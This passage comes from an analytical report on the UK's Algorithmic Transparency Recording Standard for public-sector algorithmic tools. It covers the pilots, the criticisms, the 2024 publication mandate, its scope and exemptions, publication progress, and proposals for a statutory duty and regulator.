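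The pilots gave the standard some support. The GDS team behind Related Links reports in *Opening up our code and logic for algorithmic decision-making* (2022) that completing the template helped it clarify its assumptions and justify using the tool. Aston and Durkee write in *The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* that the work brought different parts of an organisation together to consider ethics. Both accounts come from people involved in the project, but the benefit is plausible, because a team that has to explain how someone can appeal may discover that it has no appeal process.

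The Related Links record also drew outside scrutiny. Sanchez-Graells noticed from it that staff manually changed the suggested links only two or three times a month, on a website with about 600,000 pages. He asked whether the suggestions were really that good or whether nobody was checking them. The record contained enough information to raise the question but not to answer it, and the standard did not require GDS to provide an answer.

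A larger weakness is that organisations describe their own tools. The ICO's email sorter replies automatically when it is at least 80 per cent certain that somebody wants to change an address. In its record, the ICO considered what would happen if the tool missed such a request. Sanchez-Graells pointed out that the ICO had not considered what would happen if people who wrote about something else received the address-change instructions. Even simple figures can be hard to interpret. According to the Related Links record, people clicked a suggested link in about 5 per cent of visits, but the team's blog post a month later gave the share as 2 to 3 per cent. The two figures may cover different periods, but nobody independent had checked either figure.

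Kingsman and colleagues warned that organisations might treat human oversight as the standard remedy for every risk, even though people can reintroduce bias. In the QCovid record, for example, the main safeguard appears to be that doctors use the tool and are reminded to read the clinical guidance first. They also concluded that the template does not settle how ordinary citizens will understand an algorithm and its effect on them.

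Other objections concern publishing too much. One of Zilka and colleagues' interviewees feared that criminals could learn which few pieces of evidence a tool uses to predict whether police can solve a case, and take care not to leave them. The same person thought this unlikely with domestic abuse, where offenders seldom plan so calmly. To reduce such risks, the government's guidance advises organisations to leave out sensitive technical details but still explain the tool's role in a decision. The guidance offers less support for secrecy as a defence against hackers, stating that if a general description would put a tool at risk, the tool probably has weaknesses that need fixing anyway. Companies may also worry about trade secrets, but the template requires only general information, and 97 per cent of the suppliers consulted supported the policy.

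These risks seem manageable for most tools. Getting unwilling organisations to write useful records is harder. Sanchez-Graells expected the quality of records to fall as their number grew and the pilot teams' support disappeared. Zilka and colleagues thought compulsion might eventually be reasonable for high-risk tools, but warned that officials who saw no value in the records might write the bare minimum.

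## Compulsory publication: which tools count and what has been published

The pilots relied on volunteers, and few came forward. The public repository on GOV.UK held only six records in May 2024, according to figures the Government Digital Service (GDS) released a year later. By then the government had made publication compulsory for its own departments, without passing a law.

### What "mandatory" means

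According to the public sector technology site UKAuthority, the Conservative government made the standard "a requirement for all government departments" on 6 February 2024, in its response to a consultation on AI regulation. The government also said it planned to extend the requirement to the wider public sector over time. Officials began the rollout in March. The Labour government elected that July kept the requirement and set out the details on 17 December in the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024).

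Accounts differ on when the requirement began. The technology minister Ian Murray dated it to February 2024 for both departments and arm's-length bodies, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). *Designing transparency for government AI* gives 2025. The government made the decision in February 2024, but there was no published rule on which arm's-length bodies it covered until that December. GDS was still turning its attention to these bodies in 2025, so the later date probably reflects when the requirement first affected many of them.

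In February 2026, Murray described the requirement as "a policy mandate rather than a legislative requirement", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). No Act of Parliament obliges a department to publish a record, and no regulator can fine it for failing to. Murray said the government enforces the policy through its controls on digital spending. A team must commit to publishing a record before it receives money for a tool within scope.

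The spending rules are looser than that. Under the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), a team going through spend control must explain how it will meet the commitment only if its request has a high rating for risk and importance or an assurance rating of "control". A plan to publish later is enough. A team that answers "no" must give its reasons, but this "will not lead to an automatic rejection". Spend control also applies only when a team requests money, so it probably misses tools that staff build themselves or switch on in software the department already pays for.

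### Which organisations it covers

The requirement applies to ministerial departments, to non-ministerial departments such as the Competition and Markets Authority, and to arm's-length bodies that provide public or frontline services or routinely deal with the public. HM Land Registry and the prison and probation service are included. The first phase covered 16 ministerial departments and the tax authority, HMRC, and the second covered everyone else in scope. The government left out bodies that have little contact with the public, such as the National Infrastructure Commission, and any organisation outside the Freedom of Information Act, including the intelligence agencies.

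The requirement also excludes councils, police forces and hospital trusts, although the government recommends that they use the standard. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland make their own policies, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom*, and Scotland has committed to something similar.

Anyone curious about a particular council, police force or hospital therefore has to search for it. In June 2026 the menu of organisations in the UK government's repository, *Algorithmic transparency records*, listed nine of more than 300 English councils, NHS England, and two police organisations, both of which had taken part in the pilots. The menu was incomplete, because it omitted the Information Commissioner's Office, another pilot participant.

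The council in the benefits example could therefore use software to rank 10,000 claims a month without publishing a record, but the Department for Work and Pensions would have to publish one if it used the same software in the same way.

### Which tools count

A tool needs a record if it has "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect" or interacts directly with the general public. The requirement starts once the tool is in use, even if only as a pilot.

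A tool has significant influence if it meaningfully assists, supplements or fully automates a decision, which can include sorting or scoring cases at an early stage. A decision has public effect if it affects any person or group, whatever their nationality or location. The government also treats a tool as affecting the public if it directly processes something people send in, such as applications or complaints.

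A chatbot on a public website needs a record even if it only directs people to the right page, because the second condition requires only contact with the public. A similar chatbot that helps a department's own staff with computer problems doesn't need one.

A tool that produces a risk score needs a record even if an official can overrule the score, because the tool still assists the decision. One of the government's examples is a tool that scores the risk of harm associated with a detainee and recommends how much caution staff should take. A tool that only decides which caseworker handles a case needs a record if the organisation finds that the way it assigns cases could affect the outcome. The Home Office published a record for one such tool, its Complexity Application Routing Solution for visits, in a batch that the UK government released in December 2024.

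Whether a writing assistant needs a record depends on the text it is used on. Civil servants don't need one when they use Microsoft Copilot to summarise an internal meeting. But a department does need one if it uses similar software to summarise the public's responses to a consultation. Officials still read the summary and make the decisions, but they may never see a point that the software leaves out.

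A tool that drafts replies to letters from the public falls between these cases. If an official has already decided what to say, the draft may not influence anything. But if the tool reads the incoming letter, it processes something a member of the public sent. The UK government's repository, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, includes one such tool, Correspondence Drafter. Its owners may have decided that it met the test, or they may have published voluntarily, which the policy allows.

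Whether software needs a record can depend on how it is used. A department that uses text recognition to digitise old handwritten documents for an archive does not need to publish a record. If it uses the same software on handwritten application forms, a record is required, because the software may misread some people's handwriting and harm their applications.

The test generally leaves out models that inform broad policy rather than decisions about particular people or organisations. A forecast of total demand for a service is out of scope, while QCovid was in scope because it affected the advice given to individual patients. This sensibly limits the workload, but a model behind a nationwide change to benefits could affect millions of people without needing a record. The Aqua Book gives departments separate guidance on the quality of such models.

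### What departments may withhold

The government based its exemptions on the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which gives people a right to request information from public bodies. Officials consider how they would respond if someone requested a complete record of the tool under the Act. If they would release the whole record, they should publish it in full. If they would black out some passages, they should remove those or make them less specific. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they should publish nothing, though the government expects this to be rare.

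In most cases the government wants departments to give less detail rather than leave information out. A department might name the type of data a tool uses without listing each source. If a department withholds a whole field, the government recommends that it mark the field "EXEMPT" and give a reason, such as national security or the risk that people could learn to evade the tool.

Some grounds for refusing a freedom of information request don't apply. A department cannot cite the cost of answering, because it writes only one record per tool, and it should not need to cite personal privacy, because a record describes a tool rather than a person. It can withhold commercially sensitive information, but the government warns against applying this exemption too broadly. Suppliers that want to sell tools for use on the public should be comfortable with the openness expected of the public sector,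 and departments should tell them so when inviting bids.

Each organisation decides on its own exemptions. Officials with concerns can contact the team that runs the standard, but the policy makes nobody outside government responsible for approving exemptions or hearing complaints about them. The Freedom of Information Act provides an outside check, because people whose requests fail can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal. A journalist who sees "EXEMPT" in a record could therefore request the missing details under the Act. But if the department has published no record, the journalist may not know there is anything to request.

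### A slow start

The announcement produced little at first. In March 2024 the access to justice charity Public Law Project and other signatories wrote to the government about the standard. Public Law Project's *ATRS joint letter* (2024) refers readers to the charity's own register of automated tools in government. Later that year, in a press report reposted by the patient safety site PSL Hub, the charity's Caroline Selman complained of a lack of transparency about which systems existed and how public bodies used them. In November the minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that departments and arm's-length bodies had been working on drafts, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

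The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, then called for better compliance with the standard in its inquiry into government use of AI. The campaigning charity Glitch describes this in *UK public sector AI use requires accountability to protect fundamental rights*.

Elena Hess-Rheingans, who led GDS's work on data ethics, told the Open Government Partnership that ministers and senior officials had backed the requirement. She said that agreement in a meeting did not make teams submit records straight away. Large departments often had no list of their algorithmic tools. GDS asked each organisation to make one, decide which tools were in scope and write the records. In July 2025 it also began offering public bodies tailored support sessions.

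The repository held 59 records on 8 May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. The Government Digital Service puts the total at over 70 for the same month on its progress page, presumably counting records added after the 8th. The total had reached 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

The records vary widely in importance. In November 2026 the repository included tools that assess offenders' risk of reoffending and a tool that checks requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for fraud. It also included a mortgage repayment calculator and a chatbot that answers HMRC staff's questions about security policies. The chatbot probably didn't need a record under the test. A department could therefore raise the total number of records by describing harmless tools while leaving a more consequential one unrecorded.

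No one knows how many records there should be, either. On 13 February 2026, when asked whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, Murray pointed to the standard and its repository, according to Parallel Parliament. Eleven days later, in the answer about enforcement, he responded to a question about how many AI tools central government was using by saying that no single compulsory reporting system counted them all. The repository is therefore the nearest thing to a register, and there is no fuller list to check it against.

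Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026) cites a count of about 1,500 public sector AI contracts worth £3.35 billion. The repository holds 125 records, which suggests that it covers a small part of the public sector's use of AI. The difference does not show how many records are missing, because one contract can cover several tools or none that are in scope, and many of the buyers may be outside central government.

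### Whether departments published everything by the end of 2025

The Government Digital Service reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all in-scope tools identified as of March 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI* also says that the government met this target. Both statements may be accurate, but they don't cover arm's-length bodies, out-of-scope tools, or tools identified after March 2025.

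Departments identified the tools themselves. If a department overlooked a tool or decided that its influence was not significant, the tool was left off the list, and its absence could not count as a failure. The organisation that would have to write a record also decides whether one is needed, and nobody outside government has published a check on those decisions.

The March cut-off also excluded any tools that departments identified in the following nine months, when the government was encouraging them to adopt more AI. A department could have introduced a fraud-detection tool in April, left it unrecorded until the end of December and still met the target.

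Arm's-length bodies were a larger omission, because they run many of the services people deal with directly. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, for example, has a tool that decides which vehicle testing garages its officers should visit first. The agency did publish a record, but the target would have been met without it. The evidence supports only the conclusion that departments had described the tools they had found by March, which is narrower than GDS's claim that the December publication gives "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms.

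In March 2026, according to its progress page, GDS analysed published records to see how well they increased public understanding of, and trust in, government algorithms. The page mentions insights for future policy but gives no findings. Analysing the records could show whether they are clear and complete, but to learn whether anyone understands a tool better or trusts it more, GDS would need to ask people, as BritainThinks did before the standard existed.

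Gavin Freeguard of Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data, told the Open Government Partnership that he welcomed the standard but did not think it was enough to earn trust. In his view, politicians and officials also need to explain what problem each tool is supposed to solve, and ask different communities what limits they want on its use.

### Proposals for a legal duty

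The CDEI had recommended a mandatory transparency duty in 2020. Later proposals went further, calling for individuals to be given an explanation of their own cases. In November 2024, Clark answered a question about requiring public bodies to explain how and why they had reached any decision made or supported by AI. The question cited Public Law Project research comparing five jurisdictions. Clark replied by pointing to the work on transparency records. But a record describes how a tool works in general, so a benefit claimant could not learn from it why the software had picked out their claim.

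On 3 September 2026, Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, called for regulation of public sector AI. Its director, Jim Killock, said there were "no effective and coherent mandatory rules" to make these systems respect human rights. His criticism holds even if every department follows the standard, which governs what departments publish but does not limit what their tools may do. A department could comply in full by accurately describing a discriminatory tool. Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green MPs wrote forewords to the group's paper.

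On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), partly because people often don't know that AI is affecting them. Under its proposals, anyone deploying a system with significant effects would have "an obligation to state when AI systems are being used" and explain what for, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The committee also wants systems that pose a high risk to human rights to need approval before use.

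In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said that individuals should "know when AI is being used in the decisions that affect" them. Depending on how Parliament wrote it, a duty to tell them could bring back the short notice that BritainThinks' participants had asked for and the standard had dropped. A claimant would then learn about the software from a letter about the claim instead of searching GOV.UK.

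One objection is that a law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology, whereas GDS and its predecessors have revised the template repeatedly without going to Parliament. The committee's approach largely deals with this, since it would put broad principles in the Act and leave the details to codes of practice that are easier to update. Cost is a more serious difficulty, because a small council has fewer lawyers and data specialists than the Home Office. A duty without money for staff might produce the minimal records that Zilka and colleagues warned about.

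The government replied to the committee on 20 November, six days after the two-month deadline. It emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Commons Liaison Committee, which is made up of committee chairs, that agreement on international principles should come before a British AI law. He hopes to secure that agreement at a G20 summit in November 2027. The government has set no timetable for a bill, though data protection and equality law still apply to organisations that use AI.

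Burnham's proposed agreement covers human oversight, openness and incident reporting by developers, independent evaluation and beneficial uses of AI. His main concern is advanced systems that could help build their successors, so even a successful summit might do little for someone whose council uses a computer to rank benefit claims. A British law could cover that council and give an outside body the power to demand a missing record. That body would also need powers to inspect organisations' software and contracts. Otherwise it would depend on each organisation's own list of tools, as GDS does now.
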